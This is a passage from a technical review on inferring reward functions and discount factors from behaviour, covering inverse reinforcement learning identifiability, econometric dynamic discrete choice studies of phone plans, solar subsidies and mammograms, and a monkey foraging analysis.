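is possible only when at least one of the functions w and w′ is constant. They prove that, for such a pair, either no reward function explains both policies or the analyst can identify the reward up to an added constant. In an endless task the constant never affects behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first problem and another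 in the second can turn the same reward into the same shaped reward.

Checking the definition directly would mean considering every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. Write Pₐ and P′ₐ for the two transition matrices of action a and I for the identity matrix. Place I − γPₐ beside I − γ′P′ₐ, and stack the resulting blocks for all the actions. The analyst can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

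rank [I − γPₐ, I − γ′P′ₐ], stacked over all a, = 2n − 1.

The rank counts the independent equations. There are 2n unknown values, and the one that remains undetermined is the harmless constant.

If both demonstrators act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition simplifies to requiring that the stacked differences P₁ − Pₐ between the transition matrix of action 1 and those of the other actions have rank n − 1. This means that a function of the next state must be constant if its expected value never depends on the action. To see why this is enough, suppose two solutions differ by w in the first demonstrator's values and by w′ in the second's. The demonstrators share one reward function in each solution, so w − w′ = Pₐ(γw − γ′w′) for every action a. The expected next value of γw − γ′w′ is therefore the same for all actions, so by the condition γw − γ′w′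 equals a constant c. Then w − w′ = c too, and because γ and γ′ differ, both w and w′ must be constant.

The delay example, treated as a one-off choice, fails this test because no action leads back to the starting state, so adding the same amount to both options there changes no choice. The analyst can still recover both the reward and the discount factor because the example restricts the reward to a few numbers and fixes everything after the choice at zero. Rolland and colleagues prove a corresponding result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and identification is easier when there are fewer features.

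### How well this works with more states

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, the algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from all six random starting points but learned the wrong reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently found the true reward up to a constant. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth as large as the error with one policy.

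Rolland and colleagues checked their rank condition on 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held in every one. It also held in a grid world with 100 cells and four moves, where varying either the discount factor or the randomness of the moves was enough to recover the reward.

Random problems are favourable cases, because random transition matrices almost never have the structure that lowers the rank. But many practical problems contain something that the demonstrator can't influence, such as the weather or the state of the market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such an exogenous variable evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify an unrestricted reward. For example, a farmer's choice of crops can't reveal whether the farmer loves or hates sunshine, because nothing the farmer does affects the weather.

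This failure is often harmless, since a preference that can't affect behaviour in the old environment may not affect it in the new one either. In a windy grid world with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward from four demonstrators who faced different winds, but the reward they inferred still led to the right policy under a new wind distribution. They also show that two demonstrators with different discount factors in one environment are enough to predict a third with any other discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. This means that taking that action before or after any other makes no difference to where the demonstrator is likely to end up. An action that leaves the state unchanged always meets this condition.

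Restricting the reward can also solve the problem. In a model of a firm's investment, productivity varies for reasons beyond the firm's control. Two environments with different productivity volatility gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, depreciated capital and new investment, they could identify the three weights exactly. This result depends on choosing the right features, just as the delay example depends on treating the wait correctly.

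Cao and colleagues warn that even when the rank is high enough, the equations may be almost redundant, so that small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the inferred reward. Two demonstrators with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 satisfy the theorem, as do two with factors of 0.95 and 0.25. But in the delay example, the first step in calculating L is to divide by the difference between the factors. An error of 0.05 in the difference between the two demonstrators' log-odds at delay 1 would therefore change L by 5 for the first pair and by 0.07 for the second.

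A deadline can sometimes replace the second demonstrator. If the reward stays the same over time, a single demonstrator behaves differently as the deadline approaches, because fewer future rewards remain to influence its choices. Cao and colleagues show that with a known γ and a known final reward, these changes in behavior can identify the rest of the reward up to a constant. For example, observing the demonstrator's policy over any deadline of at least m + 1 steps is enough if actions have deterministic outcomes, the demonstrator can stay put in its starting state, and it can reach every other state within m moves.

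All these results take the discount factors as known, and the conditions for recovering unknown ones are stricter. A short calculation with Cao and colleagues' equations shows how much this matters for a single demonstrator in an endless task. Many IRL methods assume that the reward depends only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, and the log-odds between actions a and b depend only on

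γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, b)]v(s′).

With γ known, this can identify the reward up to a constant, under the same condition as for two discount factors, a rank of n − 1. But γ and v appear only as a product. An analyst who assumes γ′ can multiply all the values by γ/γ′ and add (γ/γ′ − 1)v(s) to the reward in each state, and the new reward explains the behaviour perfectly. So if each state's reward is otherwise unrestricted, one demonstrator in one such environment gives no information about γ, however long the analyst watches. Three delays were enough in the example because the analyst ruled out special rewards for the waiting states.

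### Goals and ways of planning

So far the analyst has known that the demonstrator makes softmax choices between discounted values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can infer from behaviour without that knowledge. They describe a demonstrator by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's biases, including impatience. An analyst who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

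Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces the observed policy. This argument, adapted to the delay example, gives the following accounts of the same choices.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Softmax over discounted value, γ = 0.5 | S = 1, L = 4 |
| Waits 73.1%, 50.0% or 37.8% of the time, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
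| Softmax over immediate reward only, γ = 0 | Choosing to wait pays 1, 0 or −0.5 more than taking S |
| Softmax that favours the lower discounted value, γ = 0.5 | S = −1, L = −4 |

The last demonstrator dislikes both rewards and tends to choose the option it dislikes more. No new delay or environment would distinguish it from the first demonstrator, because reversing both the planner and the reward never changes the policy. This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by potential shaping, which a second discount factor can often resolve.

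Choosing the simplest account of the behaviour does not reliably identify the true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running any account's planner on its reward produces the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into the planner that ignores its reward, or the greedy planner with a reward for each observed action. These degenerate accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be. Reversing an account takes only a couple of minus signs, so the true preferences and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

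The argument is less secure where it needs the sensible account of a human being to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that a full account would have to specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest program. They reply that no reasonable language would be like that, though there is no settled definition of "reasonable" here. The point about reversed preferences doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify a person's preferences.

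The delay example avoids this problem because of what the analyst assumes before seeing any choices. Softmax choice with a positive temperature makes better options more likely, which excludes both the reversed planner and the one that ignores its reward. The greedy planner is harder to exclude because it is the case γ = 0, which is allowed when γ can vary. The analyst rules it out by assuming that S and L are the same at every delay and that choosing to wait brings no reward of its own. Letting γ vary is therefore much less risky than letting the whole planner vary, provided that the analyst tightly restricts the reward.

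An analyst can test some of these assumptions. Three delays are just enough to solve for the three unknowns, so a test needs a fourth delay, where the log-odds should be −0.75. Any other value would mean that at least one assumption is wrong, perhaps because the demonstrator doesn't discount exponentially or because it dislikes waiting, and the analyst would need other evidence to find out which. Observing choices can't test the assumption that the demonstrator prefers what it tends to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they suggest that people who agree about one another's wishes and mistakes must already share some of them.

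## Discount factors estimated from people's choices in the field

The example with three delays worked because the analyst could change the delay and nothing else. Economists who study real decisions rarely have that control. They have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. A standard case is Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses and decided in each period whether to keep running a bus or replace its engine. His decisions depended on how costly he found a worn engine and how much weight he gave to later costs.

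### Taste shocks and softmax choice

In the economists' model, each action a in state s has a value Q(s, a), the sum of its reward and the discounted value of what follows. At every step, a random taste shock that the analyst can't see raises or lowers the value of each action, and the demonstrator takes the action with the highest total.

Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent and follow a type-1 extreme-value distribution, also called a Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel shock is distributed like minus the logarithm of a random waiting time, of the kind that describes radioactive decay. We can therefore imagine a clock for each action that goes off at rate exp Q(s, a), and the action with the highest total is the one whose clock goes off first. The chance of going off first is a clock's own rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

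P(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all actions b.

This is softmax choice at temperature 1. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best action in a state is log Σ exp Q(s, b), which gives

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) log Σ exp Q(s′, b).

Maximum causal entropy IRL leads to the same equation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the two models produce the same policy from the same reward and discount factor, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that both reduce to the ordinary logit model of one-off choices when γ = 0.

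The models differ only in how they explain the randomness, so results about identifying γ in one carry over to the other. An economist assumes that a commuter who unexpectedly drives to work had a reason that day which isn't in the data. In the entropy version, the commuter chooses partly at random.

### Every discount factor fits

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices alone don't determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate this result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If the reward for one reference action is set to zero in every state, then for any choice probabilities and any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function explains the choices perfectly.

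Cao and colleagues' formula, given earlier, fits any policy with any γ and any values for the states. Setting the reference reward to zero fixes those values. Write m(s) for minus the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action 0 in state s, and P₀ for the transition matrix of action 0. The values are then

V = (I − γP₀)⁻¹m,

and the log-odds of taking action a rather than action 0 are

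R(s, a) + γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, 0)]V(s′).

The analyst can therefore pick any γ, compute V and subtract the second term from the observed log-odds to get R.

This result explains why economists, like IRL researchers, usually fix γ, often at 0.95. Some instead assume a formula for the reward with only a few parameters. This can be enough to identify γ, but the estimate may then depend on a formula they chose for convenience. It can also depend on the assumed distribution of the taste shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang's result that every discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible if the analyst assumes almost nothing about that distribution.

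Setting the reference reward to zero never affects the model's fit, but it can change what the model predicts after a change in the environment. Abbring and Daljord treat this problem as separate from estimating γ, so an analyst who estimates γ successfully may still have the wrong reward.

### Changing the future but not the present

To estimate γ without assuming a formula for the whole reward, economists look for a variable that changes a person's prospects but not today's payoff. The assumption that it leaves today's payoff unchanged is called the exclusion restriction. In the earlier example, the variable is delay.

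Abbring and Daljord use an example from Finkelstein and colleagues' study of Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance scheme. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. Consider two patients near the end of the year, one who has spent $1,000 and one who has spent $2,400. Both pay 25% for a prescription today, but the second will soon have to pay the full cost. Completely short-sighted patients would cut back only after reaching the threshold, so patients who cut back as they approach it are looking ahead. This inference depends on the drug being worth the same to both patients, which may not be true if the one who has spent more is also more ill.

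Suppose, then, that action a has the same reward in states x₁ and x₂. Subtracting the log-odds in one state from those in the other removes the reward and leaves

difference in log-odds = γ Σ D(s′)V(s′),

where D(s′) is how much more action a, compared with action 0, raises the chance of reaching s′ from x₁ than from x₂. The discount factor is now the only unknown. But γ appears twice, because V also depends on it, and the equation can have more than one solution.

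Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 solve the equation. The last column of the table comes from applying the formulas above to their numbers.

| γ | Difference in future value, Σ D(s′)V(s′) | γ times that difference | Inferred reward for action a in x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.28 |

An impatient demonstrator who faces a large difference in prospects behaves like a patient one who faces a small difference. Both rows satisfy the exclusion restriction and reproduce the choices exactly, but the inferred reward in the second row is about three and a half times as large as in the first.

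Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many discount factors below any given limit less than 1 remain possible. The condition is that the demonstrator's log-odds differ between the two states, or that the difference in prospects would matter to someone whose discount factor was just above zero.

Renewing a bus engine resets the mileage to zero, so what follows doesn't depend on the earlier mileage. If action 0 removes the effect of the past in one step like this, the equation becomes linear in γ and has at most one solution. If it takes ρ steps, at most ρ discount factors are possible. The bus example still needs two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this holds for Zurcher.

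A deadline also helps, because in the last period there is no future to consider and choices reveal rewards directly. If rewards don't change over time, at most one discount factor fits the choices in the last two periods, again under a mild condition.

Magnac and Thesmar had offered a different restriction that always gives a linear equation. They assumed that the value of taking action a now instead of action 0 is the same in two states, given that the demonstrator takes action 0 next and behaves optimally after that. In the three-state example, this gives a single answer, 0.31. Abbring and Daljord object that this value already includes expected future rewards, and that it is hard to find real events that change people's prospects without changing this value. They also found applied papers that cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem to support the weaker assumption about today's payoff, which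 doesn't guarantee a single answer.

Combining several exclusion restrictions can narrow the possible discount factors, but real data may still leave the answer unclear. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows a discount factor γ of 0.17 or 0.90 and a second allows 0.07 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They then added sampling noise too small to change any choice probability when rounded to two decimal places. The solutions moved to 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no value satisfied both. Using an illustrative cut-off for how large a mismatch to accept, they could narrow γ only to between 0.10 and 0.28 or between 0.79 and 0.91.

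An analyst can sometimes detect a false exclusion restriction because no γ between 0 and 1 solves the equation. In other cases, the false restriction gives a plausible but wrong γ and rewards that fit the choices exactly, so the analyst has to defend the restriction on other grounds.

### Phone plans in China

Yao, Mela and colleagues (2012), in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*, used a change in phone tariffs to observe the same people with and without a reason to plan ahead. Customers of a large Chinese mobile operator first paid by the minute, so a call early in the month had no effect on the price of later calls. In November 2004, the operator offered some of them, chosen at random, a monthly plan. The main sample is 284 customers who chose a plan that cost 98 yuan for 450 minutes and 0.40 yuan for each further minute. On this plan, talking early in the month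 could make later calls more expensive.

Usage under the old tariff, and in the last days of the month under the new one, shows how much customers valued their calls. Given those preferences, usage earlier in the month shows how much they cared about running out of minutes. Customers in this model choose a number of minutes instead of one action from a list, but the model separates rewards from discounting in the same way as the ones above.

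Yao, Mela and colleagues estimated a weekly discount factor, γ, of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. They also fitted the model with γ fixed at the conventional value of about 0.995.

| | γ estimated at 0.90 | γ fixed at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Price coefficient | 2.15 | 1.81 |
| Recommended allowance, minutes | 400 | 325 |
| Recommended price of further minutes, yuan | 0.36 | 0.38 |

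The error in the price coefficient arises because the customers were less patient than the model assumes. Patient customers would have saved more minutes early in the month to avoid paying extra at the end. A model that assumes patience can therefore fit these customers' choices only by underestimating their dislike of high prices. The other estimated preferences changed little. Yao, Mela and colleagues calculate that an operator relying on the fixed discount factor would lose 76% of the possible revenue gain, although that gain was only about 1.1% of revenue.

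They also ran a recovery test with simulated customers whose true discount factor was 0.9 and true price coefficient was 1. With both kinds of data, the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the true values. When they fixed the discount factor γ at 0.995 for 100 simulated customers, the estimated price coefficient fell to 0.53. The recovery test is better evidence than the field result of how accurate the inferred preferences are, although it assumes that real customers follow the model used to simulate them.

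The method failed without the data from situations where the future didn't matter. In the simulations, the estimates of γ and the price coefficient were no longer statistically significant, and one run didn't converge. For the real customers, the estimate of γ was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.52, which is too imprecise to rule out any value between 0 and 1.

The free discount factor also fitted better, and fixing it worsened the fit by 29%. Yao, Mela and colleagues measured fit on the same data they used for estimation, so this isn't a test on held-out choices. It is some reassurance that the free γ still did better on one of their measures, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The fixed model's errors also match what one would expect if it assumed too much patience, with predicted usage too low in the first four parts of the month and too high in the last.

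The weekly factor of 0.90 more plausibly describes how these customers ration phone minutes within a month than their general attitude to the future. Compounded over a year, it would give a reward a year away about 0.4% of the weight of an immediate one, against 77% for a weekly factor of 0.995. The estimate also comes from people who chose the plan, though the value for a separate group of 83 customers on an 800-minute plan was similar, at 0.88.

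### Solar panels in Flanders

De Groote and Verboven (2018), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, studied a larger decision with consequences over decades. Households in Flanders, in northern Belgium, that bought solar panels received a guaranteed subsidy for the electricity they produced, initially €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. The government cut the subsidy for new buyers several times on dates announced in advance, and by the end of 2012 it was €90 for 10 years. These cuts changed the future benefits of buying panels without changing the upfront price. De Groote and Verboven estimated their main model from monthly purchases of five sizes of system between May 2009 and December 2012, in a region with 2.7 million households.

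The estimated monthly discount factor was 0.9884, equivalent to a real interest rate of about 15% a year, compared with a market rate of about 3%. Households would pay roughly 50 cents today for future benefits worth one euro at the market rate. De Groote and Verboven calculate that paying the subsidies upfront would have led to the same number of installations at about half the cost, saving the government €1.9 billion.

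All the main estimates leave γ free, so they don't show how the inferred preferences would change if an analyst fixed γ at the market rate. However, they show how much those preferences depend on using a single γ. De Groote and Verboven tried using separate discount factors for different parts of the decision, with the following results.

| What γ may differ for | Monthly discount factors | Price coefficient, per €1,000 |
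|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9884 | −0.47 |
| The value of waiting to buy | 0.9870 for financial benefits, 0.43 for waiting | −0.28 |
| Benefits other than the subsidy | 0.9933 for the subsidy and waiting, 0.9031 for other benefits | −0.77 |

In the last row, the discount factor for the subsidy corresponds to a discount rate of about 8% a year instead of 15%. Statistical tests didn't reject a single γ at the 5% level in either case, though the p-value in the second was 0.058. The estimate of the discount factor for waiting is so imprecise that almost all the information about γ must come from the subsidies. The price coefficient ranges from −0.28 to −0.77, so letting the discount factor vary in different ways leads to quite different conclusions about how much households cared about cost.

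The high interest rate may reflect households' doubt that the government would pay for the full 20 years, rather than impatience. If they expected the subsidies to stop after five years, De Groote and Verboven's estimate falls close to the market rate. The government honored the contracts, although in 2015 it introduced an annual fee for connecting panels to the grid. Alternatively, households may have largely ignored any benefits after the panels had paid for themselves.

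The earlier ambiguity between impatience and a risk of interruption appears here in real data. The policy conclusion holds either way, because upfront subsidies would work under both explanations, but predictions about other purchases depend on which explanation is right. A household that distrusts the government might still insulate its roof, because the savings on heating don't depend on a promised subsidy, but a household that discounts everything at 15% would be less willing to.

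De Groote and Verboven checked the result in many ways, including with a version of the model that has separate preferences for thousands of neighbourhoods, which again gave 15%. The estimate is therefore less likely to come from one modelling choice. But they used the same period for these checks as for the main estimates, and didn't compare a free γ with a conventional one on held-out purchases.

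### Mammograms and a disputed proof

Estimating several discounting parameters takes more information than estimating one. *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) applies a model with several such parameters to women's decisions about mammograms, which bring immediate discomfort and later benefits. Besides ordinary discounting, the model includes present bias (an extra preference for immediate rewards) and naivety (a failure to foresee one's own future present bias). A woman who skips a screening might dislike it, discount its benefits steeply, or wrongly expect to go next time. Fang and Wang found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

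Fang and Wang relied on exclusion restrictions and claimed to prove that these "generically" identify the model, which would normally mean in all but exceptional cases. In *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed that Fang and Wang's definition of "generic" is too weak for this, because a model can meet it even if its parameters are not identifiable anywhere. They also found the proof incorrect and incomplete, and concluded that the proposition has no implications for whether the model is identified. By then, several other studies had cited the proposition to support claims of identification.

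The objection removes the general argument that the data determine the mammography estimates, although the estimates could still be right. More recent work starts from narrower cases. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers a model with two unknown discounting parameters, one for ordinary discounting and one for present bias, and needs at least two exclusion restrictions to identify them.

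## Estimating one demonstrator's reward and discount factor together

Economists could estimate γ for phone customers and solar buyers because a tariff or a subsidy changed what people could expect in the future. IRL researchers often have only recorded paths through an environment, and in joint estimation they try to infer both the reward and γ from those paths. Giwa and Lee describe their 2021 method as the first to do this in IRL, though economists had been estimating both for years in closely related models. *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) corrected the method and applied it to wild monkeys.

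### A likelihood for whole paths

Giwa and Lee add discounting to Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model. They look for the most random distribution over paths that reproduces the demonstrators' discounted feature counts, in which a feature at step t counts γᵗ times. This gives each path τ the probability

P(τ) = exp U(τ) / Z, where U(τ) = Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ).

Here φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at step t, θ holds their weights, and U is the path's discounted reward. Z is the sum of exp U over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The analyst searches for the θ and γ that together make the demonstrations most probable.

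The search uses gradients, which show how the log-likelihood changes as θ or γ increases. Write fₜ for the average features at step t in the demonstrations and mₜ for the average that the model predicts. Then

gradient for θ = Σ γᵗ (fₜ − mₜ)

gradient for γ = Σ t γᵗ⁻¹ θ·(fₜ − mₜ).

The gradient for θ is the usual difference in feature counts between the demonstrations and the model, with discounting. The gradient for γ uses differences in reward instead, each multiplied by the time step t, so step 0 has no effect on it. γ goes up when the demonstrators collect more reward at later steps than the model predicts, and down when they collect less.

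The algorithm starts from random weights θ and a random γ. It solves the planning problem for these values, then follows the resulting policy from the demonstrators' starting states to find how often the model visits each state. It uses these visit frequencies to compute the gradients and takes a small gradient ascent step on θ and γ. It repeats this process with the new values for a fixed number of rounds. A penalty keeps γ between 0 and 1.

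The method treats γ differently from the weights. For any fixed γ, it picks the highest-entropy distribution that matches the feature counts. In a deterministic environment, the average log-likelihood at the best weights is minus that distribution's entropy, so maximising it over γ selects the discount factor for which this entropy is lowest.

### Zheng's corrections

Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm uses only the total expected visits to each state, because a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. With discounting, a visit's weight depends on when it happens. At γ = 0.8, visits at steps 1 and 5 have weights of 0.8 and 0.33 in the gradient for θ, and 1 and 2.05 in the gradient for γ. Zheng therefore corrected the algorithm to record the expected visits separately for each step.

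Giwa and Lee also state that the log-likelihood is concave in θ and γ together when no reward is negative, so that small uphill steps would lead to the best solution. Zheng tried to prove this and could not. An example with a single choice disproves it. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between nothing and a reward one step away, and takes the reward 88% of the time. Any reward and γ whose product is 2 fit perfectly, including a reward of 4 with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 2.5 with γ = 0.8. The midpoint of these two pairs, a reward of 3.25 with γ = 0.65, has a product of 2.11 and fits slightly worse. A concave function can't be lower halfway between two points than it is at both of them. A search over both θ and γ may therefore stop at a local optimum that is not the best overall.

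The path likelihood is a different model from softmax choice at each step, which is Zheng's most important point for interpreting γ. In Zheng's three-state example, the demonstrator can move between states 1 and 2 for no reward, or from either one to state 3 for a reward of 1. State 3 ends the task, γ is 0.1, and the demonstrator has two moves.

| Path | Discounted reward | Probability under the path likelihood | Probability under softmax at each step |
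|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 56% | 70% |
| 1 to 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 23% | 21% |
| 1 to 2 to 1 | 0 | 21% | 9% |

The difference is easiest to see in state 2, where a demonstrator who makes softmax choices at each step goes to the reward 70% of the time, just as it would from state 1. Under the path likelihood, it does so only 52.5% of the time, because discounting runs from the start of the path and a reward reached from state 2 adds just 0.1 to U. Zheng points out that the path likelihood also describes a demonstrator who doesn't discount but whose rewards shrink by a factor of γ at every step, like food that spoils.

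Building on Gleave and Toyer, Zheng shows how the two models are related in a deterministic environment with one starting state. The path likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of the actions along the path, each raised to the power γᵗ, rescaled so that the probabilities of all paths sum to 1. The powers make later choices more random, as if the temperature at step t were 1/γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, the temperature at step 20 is about eight times its starting value. Fitting the path likelihood therefore partly measures whether the demonstrator becomes more erratic over time, which has little to do with patience.

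The resulting error can be large. Suppose an analyst has unlimited data from the step-by-step demonstrator in the table, whose true reward is 1 and true γ is 0.1. The path likelihood can reproduce the last column exactly, but only with a reward of 2.08 and a γ of 0.42, which are about two and four times their true values.

### Recovery tests in simulation

Giwa and Lee tested their method on simulated demonstrators whose rewards and discount factors they knew. In a 25-cell grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.7, they recovered γ to within about 0.02 when few cells had rewards and about 0.03 when many did. In the harder case, with many rewards and a true γ of 0.8, increasing the number of sampled paths from 150 to 240 moved the estimate from 0.79 to 0.80 and improved the inferred reward.

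Giwa and Lee also used the mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 400 states. They give no error figures for this task in their discussion, but in two examples that appear to come from it, they recovered discount factors of 0.55 and 0.95 exactly.

The hardest test was object world, a grid of 121 cells in which the reward depends on how close a cell is to objects of different colours. A weighted sum of features can only approximate this reward. From 200 samples, Giwa and Lee estimated γ to within 0.02, although the inferred reward was less accurate where the true reward was negative. In one example they recovered a γ of 0.45 exactly, but the inferred reward led to a different action in one state. In another, they estimated 0.89 instead of 0.88, but the resulting policy was entirely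 correct.

These tests measure γ much more carefully than the reward. Giwa and Lee report numerical errors for γ but judge the reward mainly from colour maps and from the policy it produces in the original environment. For comparison, they mapped the errors in value for one grid with γ wrongly fixed at 0.75 and at 0.95 when the true γ was 0.8. They did not test a fixed γ on held-out paths or use the inferred rewards in a changed environment, so the tests don't show how much a free γ would improve prediction or transfer.

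The precision of the estimates is also surprising, because the simulated demonstrators always took the best action. Such a demonstrator changes its behaviour only when γ crosses certain thresholds, such as 0.47 at the jackpot fork. A grid has more thresholds, but all discount factors between two neighbouring thresholds produce the same data. The estimates could generally be within 0.02 or 0.03 of the true value only if the thresholds were very close together, and Giwa and Lee don't report how far apart they were.

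Giwa and Lee used optimal demonstrators, which tests the method on behaviour that differs from the softmax model it fits. But they did not try demonstrators that discount hyperbolically, plan only a few steps ahead or care about features missing from the model. They acknowledge that different combinations of reward and γ can give the same likelihood, and expect this problem to be worse when many states have rewards. Zheng tried the corrected method on monkeys, whose true rewards and discount factors are unknown, but not on new simulations.

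### Monkeys foraging alone

Zheng's data come from a field experiment with wild vervet monkeys that Arseneau-Robar and colleagues published in 2022. They arranged five platforms in a pentagon with 5-metre sides. Four platforms each held three kernels of dried corn, and the fifth held half a banana in a container. Lone monkeys made 782 trips, and Zheng used the 753 in which the monkey finished the course.

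The model begins when the monkey is on its first platform. Each move then has a reward of

w₁ × food − w₂ × distance.

The food value is 1 for the banana, 0.05 for corn and 0 for an empty platform, because separate tests had found a twentyfold preference for banana over corn. From any platform, two others are 5 metres away and two are 8.09 metres away. Standing still has a fixed penalty. Zheng fitted the model to 80% of the trips, separately for each type of starting platform, and tested it on the rest.

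| First platform | Trips | w₁ | w₂ | γ | Average test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the banana | 183 | 10.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −2.52 |
| Two platforms from the banana | 458 | 10.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 | −2.57 |
| The banana platform | 112 | 10.66 | 0.79 | 0.99 | −3.43 |

Under the fitted model, the most likely route from every starting point goes round the pentagon in order. Zheng concludes from the high values of γ that lone monkeys are very farsighted.

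The choice most relevant to patience is which direction to take. A monkey that starts next to the banana can eat it first, or go the other way and eat it last. Both routes are the same length and collect the same food. According to Zheng, the banana-first route was the most common and the banana-last route the second most common. Under the path likelihood, the log-odds of taking the banana first rather than last are (B − C)(1 − γ³), where B and C are the food rewards of the banana and the corn. The fitted values give odds of about 1.35 to 1, but other combinations of B, C and γ give the same odds.

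| Difference in reward between banana and corn | γ that gives odds of 1.35 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 10.1 (fitted) | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |

A monkey that goes the long way to the banana may be patient, or it may not care much which food it eats first. To tell which, the analyst needs a good estimate of w₁, and Zheng's search hardly provides one. The search started w₁ at a random value between 10 and 11, and every fitted value stayed in that range. The gradient for w₁ is the difference between the food the monkeys collected and the food they were expected to collect under the model. For trips starting next to the banana, this difference was only 0.009 on the test data. At that rate, another 60 rounds of the algorithm would change w₁ by less than 0.03.

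The preference tests allow a rough check of the fitted difference in reward. If the monkeys chose banana 20 times as often as corn, softmax choice at temperature 1 implies a difference of about 3, the logarithm of 20. The fitted difference of 10.1 implies odds of about 24,000 to 1. Zheng probably overstated the difference by treating a twentyfold preference as a twentyfold reward. But γ would still be about 0.97 with a difference of 3, so correcting this mistake alone would not change the conclusion that the monkeys discounted little.

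The data do not determine γ precisely, even within Zheng's range of weights. For trips starting next to the banana, Zheng also tried random search, which found a γ of 0.969 with similar weights. This fitted the training trips better than the γ of 0.99 from gradient ascent, but fitted the test trips slightly worse, with a mean log-likelihood per trip of −2.549 against −2.524. Over the roughly 37 test trips, that is a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5.

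Much lower values of γ fit worse, but Zheng tested this only with the weights held at their fitted values. Zheng calculated the likelihood for 50 values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99. For trips starting next to the banana, the likelihood rose with γ to a peak at about 0.98. For trips starting at the banana, it was still rising at 0.99. Since the weights were chosen to work with a high γ, these curves don't show how well a low γ would fit with its own best weights.

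On the trips that started at the banana, only corn was left once the monkey had eaten the banana, so there was no better reward to wait for. These trips still gave a γ of 0.99, which suggests that γ may not measure only patience here. A likely reason is that, under the path likelihood, a low γ predicts erratic later choices, whereas the monkeys kept going round in order until the end.

This behaviour doesn't require much foresight. A monkey that always walked to a nearest platform with food would also go round the pentagon, whichever platform it started from. In the reward model, the best immediate move always follows this route, even with γ = 0, if the banana is worth 10, each metre walked subtracts 4 and standing still is ruled out. Zheng's search started w₂ at no more than 0.1 and ended below 0.9, so it never came near these values.

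Zheng left the monkeys' first choice of platform out of the model, although it could have been informative. The banana is the best first choice for any γ below 1, because all the platforms are equally far from the starting point. But only 15% of the monkeys went there first, fewer than the 20% expected by chance. Zheng suggests that the choice also depends on which platform is closest, who is watching and how good the monkey is at getting the banana out of the container. The same factors could affect later choices, and the estimate of patience might then partly reflect them.

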